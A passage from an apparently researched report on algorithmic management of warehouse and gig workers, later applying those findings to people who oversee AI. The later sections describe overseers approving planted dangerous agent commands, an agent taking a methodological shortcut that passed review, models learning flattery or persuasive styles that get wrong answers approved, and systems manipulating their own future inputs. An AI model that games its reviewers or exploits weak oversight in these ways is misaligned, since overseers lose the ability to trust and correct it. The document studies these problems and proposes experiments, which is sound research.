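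This estimate is limited because only 179 people answered the question about why they hadn't reported an injury, and the main survey left out former workers, including anyone Amazon had dismissed after a complaint. Reporting an injury also differs from telling a supervisor that the rate is too high, because the company has a procedure for recording injuries and a worker can show visible evidence, such as a swollen wrist.

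The Polish study shows that someone can see a job's harm clearly and still accept it. In 2019, Miszczyński interviewed 78 workers at the warehouse near Poznań, most of them employed through agencies. Workers described injuries, exhaustion and constant worry about whether their contracts would continue. One said that to Amazon she was just a record in a spreadsheet, and that a manager would know what to do if she turned red.

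Yet many workers valued the job. New recruits earned 18 złoty an hour when the minimum wage was 14.70, and Amazon paid on time. Several had previous bosses who shouted at them, didn't pay for overtime or threatened to throw them out. Others liked being anonymous. A gay man who had been "a bit of a sensation" at his last job was glad to go unnoticed, and a picker was relieved that her results depended on her own pace rather than on flattering the boss.

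Miszczyński and Zanoni argue that work games don't explain this consent. Drawing on Marx, they say the same work that estranges people also frees them in some ways, by making them consumers, holders of legal rights and individuals who can expect respect. A simpler explanation for much of the same evidence is that Amazon was better than the other jobs these people had known. That would also explain the grateful workers in the American interviews. If so, workers' acceptance reflects conditions at other employers as much as at Amazon, and could fade if those employers improved, even if the tracking stayed the same.

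The picker's relief also seems to conflict with Cheon and Erickson's finding that workers needed to stay on good terms with their managers, but both may be accurate. A system that counts everyone's scans the same way can protect workers from a manager's favouritism as long as the count is right, but when it is wrong, they have to go back to the manager.

### Separating judgement from fear

Tracking probably affects both what workers think and what they dare to say, but the evidence doesn't suggest that it generally makes them less critical. Workers who were tracked more closely were more hostile to corporations, and those who had worked there longer viewed the monitoring more negatively. Financial hardship may make workers who dislike the work less likely to blame their employer, though that finding is fragile. The evidence that fear keeps some workers quiet is more consistent, appearing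 in interviews in the United States and Mexico and in the Illinois injury figures. We still don't know how many workers fear keeps quiet about the tracking itself.

Researchers could study how tracking affects workers' judgement and willingness to object by following the same workers over time, starting before their first shift. They would regularly ask about money, other job options and opinions of the company, and compare the answers with the scanner data and any changes supervisors had made to the record. They would have to keep following people who quit or were dismissed, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether workers had changed their minds or the unhappy ones had left.

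The most useful questions would be about specific errors. Suppose 100 new workers each have one wrong entry in their records in their first month. Sixty tell the researchers about it in confidence, and 30 of those also ask a supervisor to correct it. A year later, each worker has another wrong entry. If 60 still tell the researchers but only ten go to a supervisor, the workers notice errors as often as before but have become less willing to object. If only 20 tell the researchers and ten of those go to a supervisor, fewer workers notice the errors, but those who do are as willing to object as before.

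Amazon could test whether tracking had caused the change by varying the tracking, for instance by letting some randomly chosen teams go longer between scans before the system flagged a gap. Workers would need a firm guarantee that the company would never see their individual answers, and the researchers would have to convince them that the guarantee was real.

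## Whether outside checks restore oversight

A warehouse worker who is afraid to tell her supervisor about an error may be willing to tell a union, a regulator or a researcher. These outsiders don't depend on the company for shifts, but they have to find out what the software is doing, usually from records the company holds, and then get the company to change it.

### What pooled records revealed

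People in the European Union can demand a copy of the data a company holds about them under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and Britain has kept its own version of the law. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit for gig workers, makes these requests for drivers who authorise it. Uber typically sends back 40 to 45 files, which are hard to understand until someone cleans and joins them. Binns and colleagues, computer scientists at Oxford, worked with the organisation for two years and combined the files of 258 British drivers, covering 2016 to 2024. A session with 15 drivers helped them choose what to measure.

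Before 2023, Uber advertised that it took 25% of each UK fare. Then it introduced dynamic pricing, under which the passenger's price and the driver's pay vary independently, and removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly reports. Drivers suspected that Uber was keeping more. Some asked passengers what they had paid, until Uber banned drivers from asking. The files still contained the fares but no trip numbers, so the researchers used timestamps to match the fares with drivers' pay.

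Uber's average share was still 25%, but the median had risen to 29%. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, while on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Uber took a larger share of the higher fares, and drivers earned less per minute on them. A stable average can hide this pattern. If Uber kept 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share per trip would be 25%, but it would have kept £17 of the £50, or 34%.

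Before the study came out, an Uber spokesman said that the very high shares in some reports didn't hold when averaged over a week, and that Uber's share had been stable for years. The study's average supports this. Around the start of 2025, Uber also began showing drivers a weekly average, but drivers can't tell from it which trips Uber takes more from.

Counting the time drivers spent waiting for a trip, average hourly pay after inflation also fell, from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, a drop of 14%. Without waiting time, which Uber doesn't count as work, the drop was only 3%. Of 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 were worse off and 21 were better off, so any of those 21 could honestly have told a colleague that the new system was an improvement.

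Binns and colleagues also report that the amount Uber kept per hour of driving rose by 38%, from £8.47 in 2020–22 to £11.70 in 2023–24. They say they adjusted pay for inflation, but don't say they adjusted these amounts. UK prices rose by about a fifth or more between the two periods, so inflation may account for a good part of the increase.

Pooling drivers' records helps because it averages out luck. To detect a 5% pay cut, one driver would need records of roughly 560 hours before the cut and 560 after, whereas 114 drivers whose good and bad hours were unrelated would need only about five hours each before and after. But when demand falls or the company recruits thousands of new drivers, all drivers have bad hours at the same time, and pooling more records doesn't help distinguish that from a pay cut. Binns and colleagues therefore don't claim that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay.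 Their volunteers may also have had more trouble with Uber than most drivers.

They also tested how well one year's trips predicted the next year's pay, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Trips from 2021 predicted 2022 pay well (0.84), but trips from 2022 predicted 2023 pay far worse than guessing the average would (−54). Trips from 2023 predicted 2024 pay well again (0.89). So Uber had changed the rules rather than made pay random, and drivers may be able to learn the new rules if Uber keeps them unchanged for long enough.

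The audit was also limited by opacity, because Uber controlled the data. For about a year from February 2022, the field that had held the passenger's fare apparently held something else. The researchers had checked the field's meaning with drivers, and they left that year out of their analysis of Uber's share. An outsider who relied on the files alone might have published incorrect figures for that year.

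American researchers have mostly worked with fewer drivers. Len Sherman, whose work Sellers describes, compared 100 nearly identical trips by one driver along a 60-mile road. Uber reported insurance and operating costs for these trips that ranged from $13.75 to $50. The passenger's price and the driver's pay explained the difference, but the day, time and type of service did not. Sellers concludes that the algorithm prices workers rather than risk. One road is limited evidence for that, but it is hard to see why the same trip should cost Uber so much more to insure and run when the passenger pays more.

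Such evidence can reach people who can act on it. According to Zhang, policymakers want data before they regulate, but companies withhold it as trade secrets and their lobbyists discount drivers' own accounts. Binns and colleagues report that the FairFare project influenced a Colorado law requiring platforms to disclose a trip's fare, distance and direction before the driver accepts. The law also covers drivers who never shared data.

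Pooled records mainly improve one of the four conditions for oversight, epistemic access, and mostly for the researchers. A driver looking at an offer still can't tell whether it is a mistake and gains no new power over it. One British driver who challenged Uber about its share said he was told that he had seen the upfront price and accepted it.

### What European law requires

The EU has tried to make some of this information available without a two-year research project. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, applies to companies that organise work through apps and websites. Most of the directive's rules on algorithms cover self-employed drivers as well as employees.

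Platforms must tell workers in plain language what they monitor, which decisions software makes or supports, and the main factors in those decisions and their relative importance. They must do this before making changes that affect working conditions. Workers can also have their data sent directly to someone else, which would make an audit like the Oxford one much easier. From the platform's explanation, a driver could learn that demand at the destination matters more to her fare than the length of the trip. But she couldn't calculate what a particular fare should have been, so she could still miss a pricing error.

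The Directive entitles workers to an explanation of any decision that software made or supported, from a contact person with the competence and authority to discuss it. The company must give written reasons when it suspends an account or refuses to pay for work. Workers can also ask the company to review a decision, and it must reply within two weeks. Drivers would know more about these decisions, and have more power to get individual mistakes corrected, than they did when Uber's support staff sent template messages.

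The Directive also requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee automated decisions and to evaluate the effects of those decisions with workers' representatives at least every two years. The overseers must have the competence, training and authority to override the software, and platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Only a human may suspend or close an account.

On paper, this covers much of what Sterz and colleagues ask for. Training improves overseers' access, authority gives them power, and adequate staffing should leave them enough time to concentrate. Protection from dismissal removes one reason to ignore problems. But the overseers still work for the platform, and the Directive doesn't expressly forbid the platform from paying them a bonus for clearing cases quickly. It also doesn't expressly require the human who closes an account to be one of these trained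 and protected overseers.

If an evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed someone's rights, the company must take the steps needed to prevent a repeat, which can include changing the system or switching it off. Unlike most drivers' workarounds, this would correct the fault for everyone. But pay can be low and unpredictable without being discriminatory or illegal, and in the two years between evaluations, a platform could introduce a new pricing system and replace it.

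One rule restricts steering itself. According to EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety at work, the Directive bans using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on platform workers. It defines platform workers as people in an employment relationship, so a self-employed driver would first have to show that she is really an employee. A court might then have to decide whether a bonus for accepting every trip counts as undue pressure.

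Little of this is in force. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met some of the requirements, as Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) had counted three countries, without Lithuania, in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. Germany had not published a draft by late September, according to Eurofound (2026).

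Article 14 of the AI Act applies more widely. The high-risk systems it covers include those that employers use to monitor performance, decide on dismissals or assign tasks based on people's behaviour. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret and override their outputs, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their own automation bias. This last requirement is the only one of these European rules that directly addresses a system's influence on its overseer, but awareness may not be enough, as Mason found with her Lyft rating.

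The Article 14 duties don't apply yet either. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Even then, the law will leave gaps. Aloisi and De Stefano point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (2026) that the Directive covers only platforms, while the AI Act doesn't cover management software that falls outside its definition of AI. A warehouse system that counts scans and issues warnings by fixed rules might fall outside both. It could also comply with the GDPR while setting an unreasonable work rate, because data protection law isn't designed to judge targets.

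The planned Quality Jobs Act is meant to extend protections of this kind to ordinary employment. As of 30 November 2026, the European Commission had not yet adopted its proposal, but the responsible commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped it would do so in early December. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text.

### Quotas that workers can see

Since January 2022, a California law known as AB 701 has required large warehouse employers to give each worker a written description of every quota that applies to her and of what could happen if she misses it. They can't enforce a quota that prevents her from taking her breaks or using the toilet. If she thinks a quota has done so, she can ask for her speed records for the past 90 days. If the company punishes her within 90 days of such a request, the law presumes the punishment was retaliation.

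This law is well designed for a worker who can see that her record is wrong but is afraid to say so. It gives her evidence and a reason to think she won't lose her job for using it. A picker who opens a menu on her scanner before going to the toilet could challenge the rule instead of tricking the software. But the law sets no maximum rate, and it relies on workers to notice violations and report them.

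In June 2024 California's Labor Commissioner announced fines of $5.9 million against Amazon for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon had argued that it evaluated workers by comparing them with their peers, and it appealed the fines, saying it had no fixed quotas. A target that moves with colleagues' speed can be even harder for a worker to check than a fixed one, so exempting such targets from the notice requirement would encourage companies to use the more opaque system.

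The fines show that a regulator was willing to enforce the law, but not whether targets fell or fewer workers got hurt. New York, Minnesota and Washington passed similar laws in 2022 and 2023, which took effect at different times. Researchers could compare injury rates before and after each law took effect with rates at the same company's warehouses in other states. But many injured workers don't report their injuries, so a law that made them less afraid to report could increase recorded injuries even as the work became safer. A confidential survey in the same warehouses would help separate changes in reporting from changes in safety.

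### When software closes the account

Drivers who are permanently deactivated lose their remaining power over the app, and regulators and courts have challenged companies over this. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. Uber's software had suspended drivers when it suspected fraud or found their ratings too low, and had permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, no human intervened in these decisions. The GDPR generally prohibits companies from leaving such significant decisions entirely to software.

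In 2020, a French human rights organisation complained to CNIL on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The case passed to the Dutch regulator because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. This also benefited drivers who had not complained.

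It is less clear how much the regulators contributed. Uber said it had discontinued the policies years ago and that its current process includes human reviews and appeals, according to a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026). It may have changed the policies because of the complaint or for its own reasons. The drivers waited six years for a decision, which Uber has appealed. Three earlier Dutch fines on the company were also unresolved (Rijo, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026).

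Adding a human to the process may not help much. Another group of drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam after it deactivated them for alleged fraud. In 2021 a district court accepted that Uber's staff had been sufficiently involved in the decisions. Two years later an appeal court disagreed, finding the human involvement little more than symbolic. Both courts judged the same company's process, so a rule that merely requires human involvement leaves a lot of room for argument.

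Courts can also find faults in how a system treats people who keep their accounts. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts after they had missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. Like a warehouse scanner, the system recorded absences but not the reasons for them. Riders could have explained those reasons to anyone who asked, but it took a court ruling to establish that the company had to consider them.

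Later review does catch mistakes. Simet and Bacciarelli report that nearly half of the deactivated workers in Human Rights Watch's Texas survey were later cleared of wrongdoing. That small sample can't show how often platforms wrongly deactivate workers, and some of those who weren't cleared may also have been innocent. But clearing workers afterwards doesn't restore the working days they lost, which is a good argument for having a human check each case before deactivation.

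### Asking workers before the system starts

Some faults would be cheaper to prevent than to litigate. Milanez's *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* describes an OECD laboratory experiment with workers from three German manufacturing firms. The researchers varied a simulated management system in ways that affected both productivity and the quality of the work. Workers, managers and members of the employees' elected works councils then discussed how to design it. The discussions showed that they could agree on a design they thought would preserve the productivity gains and improve people's jobs.

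Aloisi and De Stefano cite this as a finding that consultation preserved productivity gains while improving job quality. This slightly overstates the result, which rests on participants' judgments in a simulation. A year of data on output and staff turnover from a real production line would be better evidence. German works councils also have a legal right to co-decide on technology that monitors employees, which gives managers a reason to reach a deal with them. Uber drivers rarely have a comparable right.

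Consultation could still fill a gap that the other measures leave. An elected representative can say that the rate is too high without revealing who complained, and she wants to find problems because that is her job. Her power depends on what happens if she says no. Aloisi and De Stefano therefore argue for collective bargaining, since workers have no real influence if the company tells them about a system just before installing it.

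Companies' own accounts suggest that real consultation is uncommon. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, notes that 63% of firms in an OECD survey said they consulted workers about these systems, but mainly managers. Managers may not understand the software either. In the OECD survey, which covered more than 6,000 managers in six countries, their most common concern was unclear accountability for wrong decisions, followed by difficulty following the software's logic.

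### Cost, evasion and token review

Expense is not a very convincing reason for companies to avoid human checks on account closures. If a reviewer costs €40 an hour and spends half an hour on each proposed suspension, the check adds €20 per case, which is probably less than a full-time driver loses in a day without the app. Reviewing every fare that way would cost more than many fares are worth, but the Directive doesn't require it.

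Delay is a more serious problem. If a passenger reports an assault at three in the morning, the driver can keep working until somebody reads the report. The company can employ someone to read urgent reports at night, though a large platform can afford this more easily than a small one.

Outside audits also cost money, and the company doesn't usually pay for them. Binns and colleagues warn that getting data from platforms often takes lawyers and complaints to regulators. They and Worker Info Exchange relied on a university programme and several foundations for funding. An audit that depends on grants may never be repeated. If the Directive's rules on data work, repeating an audit should become cheaper.

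Companies can also avoid the rules by using subcontractors. This is common in German food delivery, and *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a ban on it. The Directive requires states to give subcontracted workers the same protection as people who deal with the platform directly, but a rider may still have trouble finding out which company is responsible for a decision, and each additional subcontractor makes that harder.

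The companies argue that publishing how they detect fraud would teach dishonest drivers to avoid detection. This is a good reason not to publish exact thresholds, but it doesn't justify hiding them from everyone. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* calls for a public register that ranks the factors in each algorithm by importance, and suggests that collective agreements could give workers access to more detailed information in confidence. An auditor could also check the exact rules without publishing them.

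Token review is worrying more because nobody would notice it than because it is a legal loophole. A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are paying attention. Privacy International wants companies to disclose how much authority their reviewers have and what training they receive. Disclosure would expose the worst arrangements, but a reviewer with training and authority may still follow the software's recommendation without thinking.

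A company could test for this using old cases in which a thorough investigation has established what happened. It would show some reviewers each file with the software's recommendation to suspend, and others the same file without it. If the first group suspends 90% of the innocent drivers and the second group 30%, the recommendation is overriding the reviewers' judgement, and the company has little reason to trust their approvals. The test should include guilty drivers too, since the recommendation may help reviewers catch fraud they would otherwise miss.

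Four states met the Directive's deadline and others didn't, so the effect of the law itself can be tested. Independent investigators could re-examine a random sample of accounts suspended before and after the new laws took effect, in those four states and in several late ones. They would record how many suspensions were wrong, how long innocent drivers waited to get back to work, and whether the same fault later affected other people. Counting successful appeals wouldn't be enough, because appeals can become rarer when companies make fewer mistakes or when drivers give up. The comparison could miss a real improvement if platforms adopted one procedure for the whole EU, since drivers in the late states would benefit too.

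## How far findings about workers apply to people who oversee AI models

Most of the evidence on steering people's behaviour comes from drivers and warehouse workers. People who oversee AI models differ from these workers in several ways, some of which make their job easier and some harder.

### What changes when the system is an AI model

Appointed overseers with training and authority should be better able to object than drivers or warehouse workers. But they may look less closely than drivers do, since overseers on a fixed salary earn the same whether or not they find a fault. Some people who supervise AI even have an incentive to miss faults. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody oversee an output they would benefit from approving, but users of AI agents nearly always benefit, because approving the output lets them finish their own work.

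The source of the steering also matters. Uber chose to offer streak bonuses, so drivers know whom to blame and a regulator can demand the documents. Training may instead teach a model to flatter people without anyone at the developer having chosen this. Such steering is harder to find, because a company can't disclose what it doesn't know about. It may be easier to remove, since a developer has less reason to defend an accident than Uber has to defend its bonuses, unless the flattery brings in customers. Outsiders can also study a public model directly by asking it the same question a thousand times and changing one word, whereas Binns and colleagues had to collect drivers' files to find out how Uber's pay had changed.

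The findings about workers are least useful for understanding persuasion. The apps steered people mainly through money and missing information, and perhaps the closest they came to making an argument was a message about high demand when a driver tried to log off. A driver can calculate what a bonus is worth to her, but an overseer who asks a model about a doubt gets a reply to that particular doubt, which may be correct and useful or wrong and convincing. The conversation does leave a transcript, so a colleague who wasn't involved can check it later.

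Many AI users don't depend on the system for their income, and most people who dislike a chatbot can stop using it. Findings about workers' fear and debt therefore shouldn't apply to them, though the developer doesn't learn what was wrong if they leave without saying why. Those findings may well apply to a programmer whose employer expects her to use an AI agent, or to someone who makes a living rating AI outputs.

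The biggest disadvantage AI overseers have compared with other workers is that they get less feedback on their decisions. A driver notices a bad fare, and a warehouse worker notices when a conveyor has stopped. A rater who picks the worse of two answers may never find out. She can make thousands of comparisons and learn which ratings the platform accepts without learning which ones were correct.

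### Paid raters

People who rate AI outputs for a living judge a model while software manages them, so they have much in common with both drivers and overseers. The Nation (2025) cites an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors.

Their pay varies widely. Moneywise reports that Mercor, which supplies doctors, lawyers and other professionals to AI companies, pays its contractors a total of more than $2 million a day, and that some of them complain of intrusive surveillance. According to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, the Google contractor GlobalLogic at first paid its full-time "super raters" $28 to $32 an hour and later hired people through other firms for $18 to $22. A British worker described in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*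 earned $15 an hour for 36 hours of work but nothing for 12 hours of training, an average of $11.25 an hour.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the campaign group TechEquity, has the most detail on how such people work. The two groups surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Median pay was $15 an hour, and 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities.

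Time limits most directly affect how well these workers can judge a model. In the survey, 69% had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of that group said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A worker at Telus, another contractor, described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that could last three hours, and said the company paid only for the five minutes. At $15 an hour, someone who spends ten minutes on a five-minute task earns $7.50 an hour for it. This gives workers a financial reason not to look again, even if they suspect something is wrong.

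Raters can sometimes skip a task they don't have enough time to judge. More than 60% did so at least occasionally, and a third did so every week. Skipping is more sensible than guessing, but somebody else may then get the task. If careful raters keep skipping the hard tasks, the raters most willing to rush will end up doing them. AWU-CWA and TechEquity add that in late 2024 Google stopped encouraging raters to skip answers that needed expertise they lacked, and began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood.

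Many raters don't know what counts as good work, and only 14% of those surveyed found the measures for staying in good standing completely clear. A business expert who had worked for Outlier, an AI training platform, said a non-expert had marked down one of their responses. Managers there often told people to raise their average by doing more tasks instead of appealing. Under those conditions, a rater who wants to keep the job should predict what the reviewer will say, which may differ from the correct answer.

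Suspensions can be just as hard to understand. In the survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. One former Outlier worker lost access for three months, got it back after a manager stepped in, and concluded that the software had flagged the account for no good reason. The newsletter Breaking Even (2026) found similar complaints on Reddit in April 2026, including some from people whom Outlier had removed "for quality reasons" with a score of 4.50. However, people with a grievance are more likely to post, so these posts are weak evidence of how common such removals are.

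The survey's percentages may also be too high for raters in general. The union and TechEquity, which both campaign for better conditions, recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, and the respondents did many kinds of data work besides rating. More importantly, the survey didn't measure accuracy. Workers said deadlines made their work worse, which is plausible, but nobody appears to have published a test of how much worse.

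Raters could also save time by having a chatbot do the rating. There is no published figure for how many do, and the nearest evidence comes from academic research. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had paid online workers to write free-text answers, 44 had noticed answers that seemed to come from a chatbot. The figure was 60% among researchers with over five years' experience, either because they were better at spotting such answers or because they had run more studies. The main clues were writing style and suspiciously fast completion. A rater who only chooses between two answers leaves no prose to inspect, so her employer would find chatbot use harder to notice.

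A contractor's quality checks might even encourage this. In an experiment described in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 online workers labelled texts from published studies, with copying and pasting disabled. The workers agreed with human coders less often than language models did. The experiment didn't vary pay or deadlines, so we can't tell from it why the workers did worse, and two people can agree and both be wrong. But a contractor that scored raters on agreement would tend to reward those who secretly used a model. Like the warehouse workers who scanned a sheet of printed barcodes, they would look more productive or reliable than they were. Their ratings would no longer be a human check, and could carry one model's mistakes into another's training.

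### People who approve an agent's actions

The 97% approval rate for permission requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, doesn't by itself show poor oversight. If one request in 500 is dangerous, a perfect overseer would approve 99.8% of them. An overseer who approved 97% could have rejected every dangerous request or none. Finding out which requires secretly adding a request that a careful person would refuse.

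Anthropic ran coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands, so most of them were recognisable as dangerous. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

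This is strong evidence that people approve things they shouldn't, though it may not be a fair measure of how people behave when doing their own work. The testers weren't risking their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for its automated checker. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. If fast clickers were more likely to see it late, part of the drop reflects differences between the testers rather than fatigue. Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, because more than 80% of testers approved the command even early on. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

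Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users can disable all permission requests to escape the constant clicking. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point done this or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. This is riskier than careful checking, but it leaves a less misleading record than reflexive approvals do, because anyone who reads it can see that nobody was checking.

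Approving requests is also only part of how people supervise agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started work. They set limits on what it could do, drafted a plan with it and split the work into pieces small enough to test. They rarely watched it work and did most of their checking at the end. A developer who has ruled out the worst actions and will read the finished code can reasonably skim the requests in between, so someone who approves nearly everything may still be supervising the agent well.

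How closely developers checked code depended partly on the stakes. One read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on the code, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. That looks more like good judgement than fading attention. But the developers' knowledge also limited what they could catch. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that it all "looked legit". Someone so new to a language could easily miss a mistake that an expert would catch, however carefully they read. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, which helps only if the two don't tend to make the same mistakes.

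Using an agent can also leave developers knowing less about their own projects. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size because the agent had written the code. Whenever an agent fixed a mistake, developers felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. These are the developers' own accounts, and 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks. Anthropic now promotes leaving agents to run for hours, which probably makes the final review harder.

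A final review can miss a faulty method when the result is correct. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, followed a computational biology lab that tests agents on routine research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The scientists at first thought the agent had succeeded, and found the shortcut only when they went through its steps.

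They also described a subtler problem, in which an agent moves data between two programming languages, one that numbers video frames from zero and another that starts at one. Every label then shifts by a frame, but the graph still looks plausible. A driver who gets a bad fare can notice the lost money, whereas a scientist would see no reason in these results to check them again.

The lab's scientists knew the subject, and their job was to test agents. An ordinary user who gets a plausible number has less reason to reconstruct how the agent reached it, and doing so can take a while. Passi and Singh cite a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to work out which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart.

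### What carries over

Paid raters report unclear scores, unexplained suspensions and deadlines that work against accuracy, which directly supports applying the findings about opacity and insecurity to them. The effect on their judgement is still an inference. Closely tracked warehouse workers were, if anything, more critical of their employer, though fear kept some of them quiet. Raters might likewise see that an answer is wrong but give it the score they expect the reviewer to give. Or they might be too rushed to notice the error, in which case protecting them from suspension wouldn't help much.

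There is some evidence that when people who supervise agents work around a fault, they too leave it unfixed. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that trying to redirect an agent that had gone off course didn't work, so the developer stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again. This rescues the task but doesn't fix the agent for other users unless its maker learns from such restarts.

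Other parallels are only analogies so far. The drivers Cameron studied felt in charge because the app gave them many small choices. Passi and Singh observe that builders of agents put more effort into letting users step in than into helping them understand what the agent is doing. They quote OpenAI telling users of ChatGPT's agent that "you're always in control". Frequent approval requests may well make users feel in charge too, but none of these studies tested this. We also don't know how often users approve a doubtful command just to finish their task, as a driver might accept a poor fare to keep a streak.

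No study of workers or of people who oversee AI models has combined steering with oversight. The apps steered drivers who had no model to oversee, and Anthropic's testers oversaw an agent that wasn't trying to win them over. Researchers could hire and train people to review an agent's work and plant one serious fault in each session. They would randomly assign reviewers to hourly pay or to pay per task with a time limit, and to an agent that presented its work in a plain log or in a warm, confident summary. Afterwards they would ask reviewers in confidence what they had noticed, to separate those who missed the fault from those who saw it but didn't report it. With about 300 people in each of the four groups, slightly more in total than in Anthropic's study, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between any two groups if the share of reviewers who caught the fault fell from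 14% to 7%.

If paying by the task caused most of the harm, findings about warehouse workers would apply, and better working conditions should help. If the summary caused as much harm among people paid by the hour as among people paid by the task, better conditions wouldn't be enough. If the summary made no difference, that would be only partly reassuring, because the researchers would have chosen its style in advance, and a model trained on many people's approval might have learned a more persuasive style.

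## What happens when AI is trained on the approval of people it can influence

When people approve wrong answers because they are well presented, training on their approval can make a model more persuasive but less accurate. Researchers make three claims about this, each supported by different evidence. The first is that models influence people, which an experiment can measure by comparing what people believe or do after different conversations. The second is that training rewards models for this influence. The third is that models intend it, meaning they choose an output because of the effect they expect it to have on someone. The first two can be true without the third, because a model could learn to write reassuring answers just because they scored well.

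### How approval can teach persuasion

A model can answer the same question in different styles. Reviewers approve the answers that look right to them, and training on those approvals makes the next version write more often in the style they approved more. If that style also makes mistakes harder to spot, reviewers approve more answers that contain mistakes, and those approvals train the version after that.

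Fatigue could make this worse. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that training on tired overseers' approvals would favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which give the next overseer less to notice. They didn't test this.

In a hypothetical example, a model gives 1,000 answers in a plain style, and 800 are right. Reviewers approve 95% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, which makes 760 + 80 = 840 approvals. The model also gives 1,000 answers in a persuasive style, and 750 are right. Reviewers now approve 97% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, which makes about 728 + 200 = 928 approvals. Training on approval therefore favours the persuasive style, although it is less accurate and leads reviewers to approve 200 wrong answers instead of 80.

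The persuasive style gets more approval overall only because its wrong answers get 120 more approvals, while its right answers get 32 fewer. The company sees approval rise from 84% to 93% and may believe that the model has improved. But anyone who relies on the approved answers is worse off, because the share of them that are wrong has risen from about one in ten to more than one in five.

This outcome depends on how well reviewers catch persuasive mistakes. If they approved fewer than 45% of the wrong persuasive answers, the persuasive style would get fewer than 840 approvals and training would favour the plain style. Approval is therefore a usable signal as long as reviewers can check the work reasonably well. Otherwise, it no longer shows that an answer is right, much as a driver's acceptance of a fare no longer shows that the fare is fair once a streak bonus depends on accepting.

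### A reward that depends on someone's state of mind

Researchers had worked out much of the theory before chatbots were widely used. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a system that recommends news and is scored on how well it predicts what people will click. It can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its audience easier to predict. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is the paper's term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. Such a change can be welcome, as when a good collision alarm makes collisions rarer.

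A system can have an incentive in three senses. The incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the system's score, revealed if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and pursued if the system actually behaves that way. A recommender that has never manipulated its audience may therefore still have an incentive to do so, which a change in the training method could reveal.

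Krueger and colleagues showed this with a simple test. A program has to guess two numbers that vary around zero, so its best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict next time. With ordinary training, the program learned to make the best guess. The researchers then kept the scoring the same but added a method that trains several copies side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with duplicates of the best. This favoured copies that had made their later task easier, and many learned to make worse guesses that raised their later scores. In a simulated news service, the same method led to faster and larger shifts in users' interests.

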